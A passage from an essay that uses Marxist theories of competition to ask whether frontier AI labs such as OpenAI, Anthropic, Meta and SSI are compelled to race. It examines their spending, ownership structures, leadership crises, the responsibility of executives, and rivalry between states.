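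Commitments this large themselves compel a lab to build more capable models. Anthropic now needs very large sales for years to come, and it can hardly get them with its current models. But it chose to sign the contracts, and their total value doesn't show why. In Crotty and Goldstein's model, a heavily committed firm normally becomes more careful about new projects, unless its survival is at stake. So a lab that kept adding commitments after its growth slowed would be better evidence of coercion than one that added them during a boom.

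OpenAI's results look more like coerced investment. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. These results fit Crotty's account of a firm that accepts heavy losses now in the hope of being among the survivors. But such losses are also familiar in venture capital, and a start-up with no rivals may lose money for years while it builds a market.

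The large cloud companies have far more money to spend. Citing Bloomberg, Janata Weekly reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta spent a combined $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. It compares this with the combined $180 billion that 21 other large American companies, including carmakers, railways and Walmart, expected to spend. The shared increase does not by itself show that the four companies are reacting nervously to one another, because companies that had all read the same good news about AI would also spend more.

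To tell whether fear or hope drives a firm's spending, one would want to see how the firm responds when a rival changes course. If Meta cut its plans because Google had cut its own, that would be good evidence that rivalry was driving the spending. If Meta kept to its plans, it probably had reasons of its own. Quarterly and annual spending totals can't show how one firm responds to another.

On an earnings call in July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk if superintelligence came early.

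Both men describe the choice much as Crotty does, as a comparison between a poor investment and something worse. They also had shareholders to reassure, and saying that they couldn't afford not to invest was a convenient way to do it. Pichai added that Google would find other uses for the infrastructure if it built too much, so its equipment is not nearly as specialised as a car factory. A company that can contemplate wasting $200 billion is not close to bankruptcy. Zuckerberg seems to fear that Meta will have a lesser place in the next era of computing, which would be a serious loss but probably not the end of the company. "Invest or die" better describes the labs that sell only models.

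### Could a few giants slow down?

With four companies doing so much of the building, one might expect them to reach an understanding. Marxists of the monopoly capital school, who follow Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966), think that giant firms learn to avoid price wars. They also expect such firms to introduce new technology slowly, so that their existing equipment doesn't become worthless. Foster, in *Is Overcompetition the Problem?*, a review of Robert Brenner's work, warns against blaming all of capitalism's problems on excessive competition. If the school is right about AI, the giants could slow down when it suited them, and an executive who says that competition leaves no choice is making an excuse.

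Crotty partly agrees. He expected the survivors of a price war to restore restraint once few enough were left, and he noted that by 2000 six groups already made 74 per cent of the world's cars. But he thought restraint depends on nobody building capacity much faster than demand grows. A company with a lot of spare capacity can start a price war, so its rivals build more too in self-defence.

The cloud companies' spending plans more than quadrupled in four years, so they don't seem to be holding back, although it is hard to say they are overbuilding while chips are still scarce. They also can't keep newcomers out. If Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had informally agreed to spend less, the agreement would not have included Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese developers of the Kimi and GLM models, and would have given both companies time to catch up.

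Even if the big labs agreed to stop undercutting one another, model development might not slow, because they could spend the extra profit on larger models. Crotty, following Schumpeter, thought that restraint on prices makes profits higher and more predictable, and that firms use them to pay for long research programmes. He credited the comfortable oligopolies of the post-war decades with most of the period's innovation. Baran and Sweezy, by contrast, thought that secure giant firms would hold new technology back.

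A truce could still give labs more time. Crotty observed that big manufacturers offered their workers secure jobs while profits were safe, and withdrew the offer when competition became fierce. Careful testing of models may depend on competition in the same way, since a lab can do more of it when a three-month delay doesn't cut the price it can charge by two-thirds. The monopoly objection would then be only partly right, because concentration could relieve the pressure to hurry without removing the incentive to build more capable models.

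### Does competition have to favour capability?

A lab might also keep up by making its models cheaper, more dependable or better at one kind of work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says competition is moving in this direction because the best models have become so similar. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. That gap means people prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth's about 53 times in 100, and few customers would pay much more for such a small difference.

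Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models that run on a home computer were no more than a year behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage if its models stopped improving. The company would have to either build better models or excel at other services, such as integrating its models with other software.

There is a market for cheaper models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. They also judge that the best open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's success, and describe a widespread fear that models will become a commodity,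 with disastrous results for the labs' profit margins.

But this fear gives a lab a reason to build more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Fireworks can survive on thin margins because other companies paid to train most of the models it runs. A frontier lab has to recover its training costs, and if it specialised in today's capabilities, it would be competing with free models at ever lower prices. It can still charge a premium only for the newest capabilities. Developers also often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, so having the best large model helps a lab make better cheap models too.

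The leaderboard probably understates how much customers care about capability. People who compare two short answers may see little difference between models that perform very differently over a day of programming. In the quarter when open models made these advances, Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent over the previous quarter. Many of its customers were evidently willing to pay more for something better than the free alternatives, though this doesn't prove that they would have left if its models had stopped improving.

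Narrow products offer a more plausible way out, at least for some companies. A firm that sells a model for reading X-rays needs the trust of hospitals and regulators more than the top score on a general index. But a lab that switched to such a product would exit the general market and no longer be a frontier lab. The second premise therefore applies to companies that have chosen to compete in that market. A lab that has promised its investors hundreds of billions of dollars in growth may find it hard to leave, because few narrow markets are large enough to provide that growth.

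Competition can favour some kinds of safety. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay for one that won't delete them. But customers pay mainly to avoid risks to themselves. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, or escapes its developer's control, most of the harm falls on people who weren't part of the sale. Similarly, a firm in *The AI Layoff Trap* bears only part of the cost of its own layoffs. A lab that neglects those dangers may therefore lose few customers. And when a lab does make its agents more dependable, customers give them longer and more important tasks.

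## Compulsion and choice in the history of the labs

Customers and investors may reward the lab with the most capable model, but people at each lab still decide what to train and when to release it. According to the third and fourth premises, a lab's mission and ownership don't protect it from competition, and replacing whoever runs it would change little. Both premises assume that competition compels the labs, but "compels" can mean at least three things, and each meaning leads to a different prediction about what a new chief executive could do.

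### Selection, incentive and formation

Competition may remove the firms that hold back. They lose customers, run short of money and close or sell out to a rival, while the firms that push ahead grow. This selection doesn't require anyone to understand what is happening. In Marx's example, the employers who kept the old method would disappear even if none of them worked out why they were losing a penny on each article.

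When competition works through incentives, managers foresee the penalty and act to avoid it, so no firm has to fail for this to work. Crotty's coerced investment is one example, and another is the benevolent boss in Ganz's essay, who cuts costs to stay in business.

The process that forms lab leaders starts before they reach the top. Investors fund founders who want to build the biggest model soonest, ambitious researchers join those founders, and their companies promote people who share the goal. An executive who rose this way may not feel compelled to race, because he already wanted to.

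Suppose a lab's board replaces an eager chief executive with a cautious one. If selection is the only force, the newcomer can slow the lab down, but it will fall behind over the following months or years while the industry continues at about the same speed without it. If incentive also operates, the newcomer will see the same accounts and rivals and soon behave much like the predecessor. But this holds only for someone who wants the lab to survive and agrees with the predecessor about what threatens it. A chief executive who would rather see the company fail than build something dangerous has no reason to give in to this pressure.

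If formation is right, the board will have trouble finding any cautious candidate, since nearly everyone with the right experience wants to race. The lab might change a great deal if a court or regulator brought in somebody from outside that world. Formation therefore supports the fourth premise awkwardly, because it implies that the leader's character is very important and explains only why that character is usually the same.

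### Marx's preface and the need for a mechanism

In the preface to the first edition of *Capital*, Marx writes that he does not paint the capitalist or the landlord in rosy colours. But he treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", and says his standpoint can "less than any other make the individual responsible" for the social relations that have made him what he is.

This is mainly a statement about what the book covers, and it leaves out people's motives without denying that they have any. Marx allows that a person may "subjectively raise himself above" these relations. His friend Friedrich Engels did so when he helped run a cotton firm in Manchester while writing against capitalism, but the firm still had to sell cotton at a profit.

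In the preface, Marx also writes of tendencies that work "with iron necessity". Yet a few lines later he says that conditions in German factories were much worse than in English ones because Germany had no Factory Acts. He evidently thought that a law could change how owners behaved, even if their own good intentions could not.

The preface doesn't explain how an economic category causes a person to act. The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster argued for years about whether Marxists have to explain this. Cohen held that Marx's theory of history depends on functional explanations, which explain something by its tendency to have a certain effect. Biologists do this when they say birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The claim that the labs race because racing helps capital to grow has the same form.

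Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where natural selection shows how a useful trait spreads. He thought societies generally have no comparable process, so a Marxist who says something happens because it benefits capital still has to show how the benefit leads particular people to act. He wanted Marxists to use game theory for this. Cohen replied that there can be good grounds for a functional explanation before anyone has found the mechanism. People could reasonably believe that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach food, before they knew how evolution had produced them. He also denied that game theory could be central to Marx's theory.

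Other Marxists think Elster is wrong to demand a mechanism. *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023), an essay in the journal Spectre, criticises the school both men belonged to for the dogma of methodological individualism, the belief that social phenomena reduce to facts about individuals. But one can ask for a mechanism without holding that belief, just as one can ask how interest rates affect what builders do without supposing that interest rates reduce to facts about individual builders.

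Elster has the stronger argument in the case of the labs, because establishing a functional explanation without a mechanism would take many cases in which a practice appeared whenever it was useful. There are only a few frontier labs, and the oldest have been competing for little more than a decade. Without knowing whether the mechanism is selection, incentive or formation, one also can't tell what would happen if a lab changed its chief executive, since the three imply different outcomes.

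Competitive accumulation can meet Elster's demand more easily than most Marxist explanations. Marx's employers adopt the new method because they are losing money, so the explanation doesn't have to appeal to the needs of capital as a whole. The history of the labs gives some idea of which mechanism has operated in each.

### OpenAI's changes of form

No market forced anyone to found OpenAI. In 2015, Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a successful investor in start-ups, and would have lost nothing by staying there. In May of that year, he told Elon Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Lovely quotes a remark Altman made a few months before the founding, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would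 be great companies in the meantime.

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors out by making it a non-profit, with no shareholders expecting a return. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received well under a fifth of that in donations. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

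The cap lasted until October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The company may list on a stock exchange next. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's June 2026 statement that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, but that "it may be a while" before it went further.

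Each change made it easier to raise money, and at least one investor made some funding conditional on a change. SoftBank, which led the $40 billion funding round of 2025, had the right to cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI a direct incentive to restructure, even if no one there was greedy.

But OpenAI needed sums like that only because its founders had decided to stay at the frontier, where competition determined the cost. A non-profit that studied the safety of smaller models could have lived on donations.

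The law also affected the result. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the non-profit give up control altogether. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. As with the Factory Acts, public officials could require something that would have been expensive for the company to do on its own.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, got almost no warning. It then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had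 voted against him left the board.

People often describe this as a fight about safety. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, wanted to keep development from moving so fast that it would endanger the public, while Altman wanted a profitable company. The encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence Inc* describes concerns about communication and trust as the background to Sutskever's vote, and adds that he and others also believed OpenAI was neglecting safety to pursue commercial opportunities. Emmett Shear, the board's appointee as interim chief executive, said at the time that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

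If Shear was right, the crisis can't show whether OpenAI could have slowed down, because nobody tried to. It is better evidence on whether directors without a financial interest can control a lab. Three of the four held no shares in the company, and for several days they seemed willing to accept its collapse. The fourth, Sutskever, voted for the dismissal but then signed the employees' letter.

Selection played no part in Altman's return to OpenAI, since the company had not lost its customers. Incentives mattered, but mainly for the staff and Microsoft. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have collapsed without Altman. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft, a much richer company, was ready to employ all of them.

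Under OpenAI's rules, its owners couldn't simply overrule its idealists, though Globes implies they did by saying that investors reinstated Altman. Competition between capitals for workers, rather than for customers, decided the matter. Marx's examples in *Capital* concern firms that lose sales. A lab can lose its researchers much faster, and they take a good deal of its knowledge with them.

Altman's popularity mattered too. It is hard to imagine 700 employees signing a letter if the board had dismissed a chief executive they disliked. The crisis is good evidence for the premise that a charitable mission doesn't protect a lab from competitive pressure, but weaker evidence for the premise that the person in charge hardly matters.

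### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders also had a choice. They left good jobs at OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and in 2021 they set up another company to build large models.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In a statement of its views on safety, the company explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its founders may have feared falling behind, or they may have concluded that withholding Claude no longer kept anything dangerous out of the world. In either case a rival's release changed what Anthropic did, but only acting from fear of falling behind would count as compulsion.

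Anthropic designed its ownership with this sort of pressure in mind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), posted three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, describes a special class of shares held by a trust. The shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three. According to Anthropic, the trustees can also remove directors, and the arrangements keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

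Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic added protection for its founders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that seven people, including the chief executive Dario Amodei, control Founder LLC, which owns a single "Class F" share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes. Public shareholders get one vote per share but can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. The founders' majority applies to general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust still elects most of the board.

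The two bodies are not equally secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough of the founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The people who chose to start Anthropic therefore have the most power over it.

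Popular AI suggests that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. Disappointed shareholders can't vote Amodei out, which closes off one route by which competition might reach the executives. But customers can still buy a better model elsewhere, employees who own shares can leave if the price falls, and the company will have to raise more money at some point. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. If Anthropic has to do that, it can't ignore them completely.

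Still, Anthropic was not close to running out of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. With that cash and a majority of the votes, the founders could accept slower growth for a long time, although the company's contracts for computing power would make this harder every year.

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will adopt the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" programme only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's prospectus also presents AI that improves AI as central to the business and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Such warnings call for a little caution, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong.

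If the founders do believe the warning, they are responding to an incentive, though not quite the one Marx described. Shareholders can't punish them, and bankruptcy is a long way off. They seem to fear losing their place at the frontier, which they value because they think it matters who builds this technology. Someone without that belief would have less to fear from the same competition.

Rivalry may affect the trust as well. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic quoted the trust's chair as saying that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the trust needed leaders who understood this. Wanting such people is sensible, but it also shows how formation can affect even a body with no financial stake, if its members choose new colleagues partly for their understanding of the competition.

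### A founder whom nobody can dismiss

Anthropic borrowed the idea of founders keeping control after selling most of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock is for sale. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with well under a fifth of the shares. That control, together with Meta's enormous advertising profits, probably gives him more freedom than anyone else in the AI race.

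Mark Zuckerberg has used his control of Meta in ways that competition doesn't explain. From 2021 the company lost more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, where no rival threatened it. Its share price fell by about two-thirds in 2022, and investors complained publicly. Meta then laid off about 21,000 people in two rounds but kept spending heavily on virtual reality. Investors had some influence over Zuckerberg, but they couldn't remove him or make him give up the project.

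A different owner of Meta could have bought access to other companies' models instead of building its own, and paid out the savings as dividends. Apple came fairly close to doing this. It spent much less on AI than the other technology giants, put OpenAI's ChatGPT into its phones, and stayed in business. A change of leader would be most likely to make a difference at Meta, and the fourth premise is weakest there.

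Formation can explain part of this, since investors accepted Zuckerberg's special shares in the hope that a bold founder would make them rich. But they backed many bold founders, so that hope doesn't explain why Zuckerberg chose virtual reality and then superintelligence.

### A lab without products

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to avoid competing for customers by selling nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an approach they called a "straight shot". On its website, SSI promised that its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

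The same page promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SSI had no customers, which is a problem for the view that labs hurry because of their customers. Its founders may have wanted to build superintelligence before less careful people did, or may just have thought it would be wonderful to have soon, and neither motive depends on the survival of an individual capital.

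Sutskever thinks the market puts pressure on other labs. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people in the market "have to participate in the rat race", which exposes them to difficult trade-offs. He helped lead OpenAI for more than eight years, so his statement is useful evidence of the incentives labs face, even though it also made his current company look good.

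He argued that staying out had a practical advantage too. Other labs had raised far more than the $3 billion SSI had at the time, but they needed much of their computing power to serve customers, and many of their staff worked on sales and product features. The gap in resources for research was therefore smaller than the gap in funding. If he was right, a lab that leaves the product race loses revenue but doesn't fall behind in research as quickly as one might expect.

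When Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said it might change because superintelligence could take a long time, and because there was a lot of value in letting the world see powerful AI, which people find hard to imagine from descriptions. Only the first reason has much to do with money, since a lab without revenue can keep going only as long as its investors are willing to fund it.

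SSI has shown that a lab can survive competitive selection for a while without a product. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI had raised more than $7 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. Nvidia had just invested heavily in SSI after seeing some of its secret research, and the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

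But competition had reached SSI in other ways. Meta tried to buy the company and failed, according to i-SCOOP, and then hired its chief executive, Gross. Much of SSI's money came from companies with a stake in the race. SiliconANGLE lists SSI's backers as including Alphabet, which owns Google, and Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the race.

By August the plan seemed to be changing. Globes reported an unattributed estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. It also reported that one of them, Gavin Baker, had said the company meant to launch its first language model within days. If the estimate is right, SSI avoided pressure from customers but still came under pressure from investors, as the third premise would predict. But Sutskever had told Patel nine months earlier that he might show people his AI for the sake of the public,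 so a launch wouldn't prove that anyone had forced him.

### Starting a lab and running one

These histories are good evidence that individual choice mattered. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI could all have done other things, and each new company gave the existing ones another competitor. If the pressure to compete comes from rivals, these founders created much of it.

The small number of labs makes this argument stronger. With only three or four labs at the front, the arrival of one more can change how all the others behave, whereas in a trade with a thousand weavers it makes no difference whether one more person buys a loom.

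The founders' beliefs about AGI also left them options other than starting companies. Lovely notes that many of the first people to take the risk of extinction seriously either did very theoretical research or started AI companies. "For a different type of person", he writes, the natural response would be to try to stop others from building AGI.

A Marxist can accept all of this and reply that people start labs by choice, but competition explains what they do afterwards. Altman and Amodei may have had unusual reasons for entering the industry. Once they had investors, employees and rivals, they had to raise money, release products and buy chips like everybody else. OpenAI's change from a charity to a company fits this reply well, and so does Anthropic's release of Claude after ChatGPT came out.

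The founders kept their beliefs after starting the labs, so competition isn't the only possible explanation for what the labs did next. Someone who thinks that the right people must build AGI first will want to raise money and release products even if the firm's survival isn't at stake. When several labs behave alike, they may be under the same pressure, or their leaders may believe the same things. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which belief and competition favored different actions. Claude in 2022 is one of the few. Anthropic's leaders believed that they should wait to release it, but they stopped waiting after a competitor released its own chatbot, which gives the Marxist reply some support.

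A lab's leaders also keep making choices after its founding. Each time they raise money or sign a large contract for chips, they decide again how dependent they will be on winning. A founder who has promised investors very rapid growth may have no room to slow down two years later, but that is partly because of the promise.

Some Marxists would go further and argue that if these founders had not started their labs, others would have taken their place. This is very plausible for the period after ChatGPT, when investors were desperate to fund anyone with the right experience. It is less convincing for 2015, when OpenAI couldn't collect most of the donations it had announced and Google had few serious rivals. Without OpenAI there would probably still have been a race eventually, but it might have started some years later and with different people. Those years could have mattered a lot if researchers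 had used them to work out how to make the systems safe.

The reply therefore works best for labs that depend on outside money, and only after they have taken it. Even in those labs, leaders' beliefs can change what they do under the same competition. Sutskever told Patel that once AI began to feel powerful to the people building it, he expected fierce competitors to collaborate more on safety and all the labs to become "much more paranoid". On his view, this could happen while the labs were still competing.

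### Does compulsion excuse the executives?

In Unpopular Front, Ganz writes that chief executives "can't help themselves." If that is literally true, it seems unfair to blame them for anything they do. Critics object that saying this gives powerful people an excuse they already make for themselves, as when Zuckerberg and Pichai argued that spending too little was the greater risk.

A reader who commented on the essay in Unpopular Front raised a similar suspicion about layoffs. The reader recalled that retail chains had blamed shoplifters when they closed shops they should never have opened, and suggested that companies could now blame AI when they dismiss people they already wanted to get rid of. An executive who wants to race can similarly blame competitors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether competition was the real reason.

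One reply is that Marx's preface excuses individuals less than it appears to. Marx says he can't make them responsible for the relations in which they live, but he doesn't say they have no responsibility for their actions. A mill-owner in 1860 did not create competition in the cotton trade, but he did decide to take ten minutes illegally from his workers' meal break, while other owners under the same pressure obeyed the law.

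What the executive stands to lose also matters. We excuse a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint, but not one who opens it to avoid missing a promotion. English law doesn't accept even a threat of death as a defence to murder. Several heads of AI labs have said that their technology might kill everyone. If they mean it, the fear of losing a company, even a very valuable one, is a poor excuse for risking everyone else's life.

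The Marxist distinction between starting a lab and running one further weakens the excuse of compulsion. English courts refuse the defence of duress to a person who freely joined a violent gang and later committed a crime under threat from its members, because he should have foreseen such threats when he joined. The founders of the later labs had watched the earlier ones and could foresee the pressure that investors and rivals would put on them. Some had left their previous employer because of such pressure.

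Executives can answer that they entered the race to make it safer, and that things would be worse if they left it to others. This is a serious answer and might be right, but it justifies a choice, so executives who give it can't also claim that they had no choice.

Competitive pressure is a fairly good excuse for refusing to stop alone when stopping alone would achieve nothing. It doesn't excuse how executives act on rules that would apply to everyone. The pottery owners were under competitive pressure too, and in 1863 they asked Parliament to remove it by limiting working hours. A chief executive who says competition leaves no alternative, then lobbies against a law that would bind all competitors, can't blame competition for the lobbying in the same way. Anthropic's founders and Zuckerberg bear more responsibility here than a manager whom shareholders could easily dismiss.

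Blaming the people who run the labs can do some good, though many Marxists will still object that it distracts from the system that put them there. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, who have many offers and care what their friends think of their employer. If those researchers came to see work at a reckless lab as shameful, the lab would lose staff, and its managers would have an incentive to be more careful. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to quit and got the board's firing of Sam Altman reversed in less than a week. Employees could use the same threat to make a lab slow down.

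## When the competitors are states

The pottery owners of 1863 could ask Parliament to limit working hours because it made the law for all of them. The United States and China have no common legislature. If Congress slowed every American lab at once, the labs would have less to fear from one another, but they and their government could still fear China.

According to the Marxist economist Kidron (1977), a competing firm normally has to accept the laws and currency it finds in the market, whereas competing states have no common legal code except what they agree among themselves.

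Marxists who extend the argument about competition to states mostly draw on a theory from the First World War. In that theory, accumulation is competitive when rivals force it on a firm or state, whether by selling or by arming.

### Countries as firms

The founding text is *Imperialism and World Economy*, which the Russian revolutionary Nikolai Bukharin wrote in 1915. It extends Marx's account of centralisation beyond the single firm. In Bukharin's account, small firms merge into large ones, large firms combine into trusts, and banks tie a country's trusts together. The national economy eventually becomes "one gigantic combined trust whose partners are the financial groups and the state". As competition weakens within each country, it intensifies between countries, and war comes to resemble a corporate takeover. When Germany seized Belgium, one industrial economy absorbed another, and when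 Britain seized Egypt, an industrial economy absorbed one of its suppliers.

The methods of competition change as the competitors grow. Independent firms compete by cutting prices. Trusts also deny their rivals raw materials and credit, and some American ones hired gangs to blow up oil pipelines. States add tariffs, guaranteed orders for national firms and, as a last resort, armies. When one country improves its weapons, the others have to respond, which Bukharin saw as another case of competition in general.

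He printed figures on military spending per head in eight countries. It rose in all of them between the 1870s and 1908, and nearly doubled in Germany, where his figures start in 1881. He also wrote that arms were taking an ever larger share of government budgets. That was true of six of the eight, but the share hardly changed in Germany and fell in Austria-Hungary (he notes that the figures for both leave out some spending). These numbers fit an arms race, but they can't show that the countries were behaving like businesses.

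Bukharin admitted that a country is less centralised than a real trust. His theory still depends on a country's capitalists and government wanting roughly the same thing. It also leaves open how to treat a state that has abolished private capitalists.

### Cliff on the Soviet Union

Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who led a small socialist group in Britain, first gave his answer in 1948 in *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*. A later version of the book, *State Capitalism in Russia*, sets out the argument at length.

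Cliff starts by conceding that Russia, taken by itself, worked like one enormous factory, and he found nothing inside it that forced anyone to accumulate. In a market economy, a shortage of shoes raises their price, which makes shoemaking more profitable and draws in investors. In Russia a shortage might also raise the price, but nobody would make more shoes unless the planners decided they should. Prices helped the planners keep accounts but did not direct production. Workers could hardly sell their labour in a market with only one employer.

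He then asks what determined how this factory divided its labour between machines and shoes. Without foreign rivals, the planners could have chosen any division. But the Soviet state, like the owner of a single firm, had to match its rivals' technology, so it held wages down and invested the difference.

Cliff concluded that this pressure came mainly from military competition. Foreign trade can't have been the main source, because Soviet exports and imports together fell by about three-quarters between 1913 and 1937, while industrial output multiplied. A state preparing for war needs particular goods, such as tanks and aircraft, whereas a private manufacturer will make whatever earns a profit. But the state wants those goods in order to beat its rivals, just as a firm wants its product in order to sell it. On this account, Soviet planners had to put machinery before consumption for much the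 same reason as a mill-owner did, even though they had no shareholders.

### Is an arms race competition between capitals?

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel, also a Trotskyist, argued against this theory for more than twenty years. Mandel (1969) asked readers to imagine that the workers of General Motors had expropriated the owners and started producing for their own needs, selling nothing outside. The capitalists around them would threaten to take the company back, so the workers would have to divert some of their output to weapons and would have "a powerful incentive" to make those weapons more and more advanced. This would be true whether the workers ran the company democratically or a gang of foremen had seized power. But nobody there would have to sell anything to survive, investment would not flow to whatever was most profitable, and there would be no slumps. Mandel therefore thought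 that calling this capitalism was just wordplay.

Mandel (1990) put the objection more exactly in *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts*. Capitals compete through exchange, so a firm with high costs loses sales and eventually closes. For the arms race to work like that, the Soviet Union would have had to buy foreign weapons whenever they were cheaper and shut its own high-cost factories. According to Mandel, it had not closed a single arms factory for this reason in seventy years. *Misunderstanding Capitalism* reports a related objection from Moody, another Marxist, that replacing competing capitals with states does "fundamental damage" to Marx's theory of falling profits.

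Chris Harman, a follower of Cliff, replied in the same issue of International Socialism with *Criticism which does not withstand the test of logic* (1990). He pointed out that Western arms makers don't face much of a market either, since governments often pay their costs plus a margin and no modern state lets the market close an industry it needs for war. Harman's main point was that a state that cannot "outshoot its rivals" eventually risks defeat.

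His best evidence comes from farming. The Soviet government had planned to invest heavily in agriculture in the late 1960s, but in 1970 the country made only about half the tractors and trucks it had planned. Official statisticians explained that the international situation had not allowed as much investment in farming as intended. If they were telling the truth, rivalry with other states led Soviet planners to divert resources from farming.

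Mandel could accept that, since he never denied that the arms race affected the Soviet economy. His point was that it did so without a market. This matters because a firm learns every few months whether it is keeping up, while a state may find out only when it fights a war. By the estimates Mandel cites, the Soviet economy wasted 30 to 40 per cent of its resources and still carried on for decades, which few firms could have done. So selection works slowly on states, and most of the pressure on their leaders comes from what they expect a rival to do.

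Such pressure also leaves leaders with many choices about how to respond. Mandel (1970), in *The Mystifications of State Capitalism*, argued that Stalin's methods weakened the Soviet Union militarily, and that better-paid workers and a lower rate of investment would have produced more. The arms race could explain why the Soviet Union industrialised quickly but, if Mandel is right, not why it used Stalin's methods.

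### Two kinds of rivalry

The British theorist Alex Callinicos comes from the same tradition as Cliff, but in *Imperialism and global political economy* (2005) he distinguishes two things Cliff ran together, economic competition between capitals and geopolitical competition between states. Geopolitical competition is older, since feudal rulers fought over land and built up armies long before there were factories. Callinicos dates the merger of the two to the late nineteenth century, when great powers came to need modern industry to arm themselves, and firms with interests abroad wanted a strong state behind them.

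After 1945, economic and military competition became partly separate again. Japanese and German firms took markets from American ones, but this rivalry carried little risk of war because all three countries belonged to an alliance led by the United States. Callinicos predicted that the end of the Cold War would bring back the great-power rivalries of 1870 to 1945, but later accepted that he was wrong.

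When the French lab Mistral releases a good model, American labs may lose customers, but Washington doesn't treat the release as a threat to national security. Many American politicians did see a threat when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released one. The two releases could cost an American lab the same sales, so something other than lost sales must explain the alarm about DeepSeek.

In a passage quoted on the blog Progress in Political Economy, Callinicos treats the system of states as "a dimension of the capitalist mode of production". This is hard to reconcile with the long history of rivalry between states before capitalism, unless it means only that modern states compete with the resources capitalism gives them.

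According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2025), people care about the answer because cooperation can solve war and climate change if states' rivalry causes them, but if capitalism is the cause, they will last as long as it does. But the Factory Acts limited competition among capitalists without abolishing capitalism, and abolishing it might not be enough, since two socialist countries might distrust each other too much to cooperate.

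### Chips, DeepSeek and help from the state

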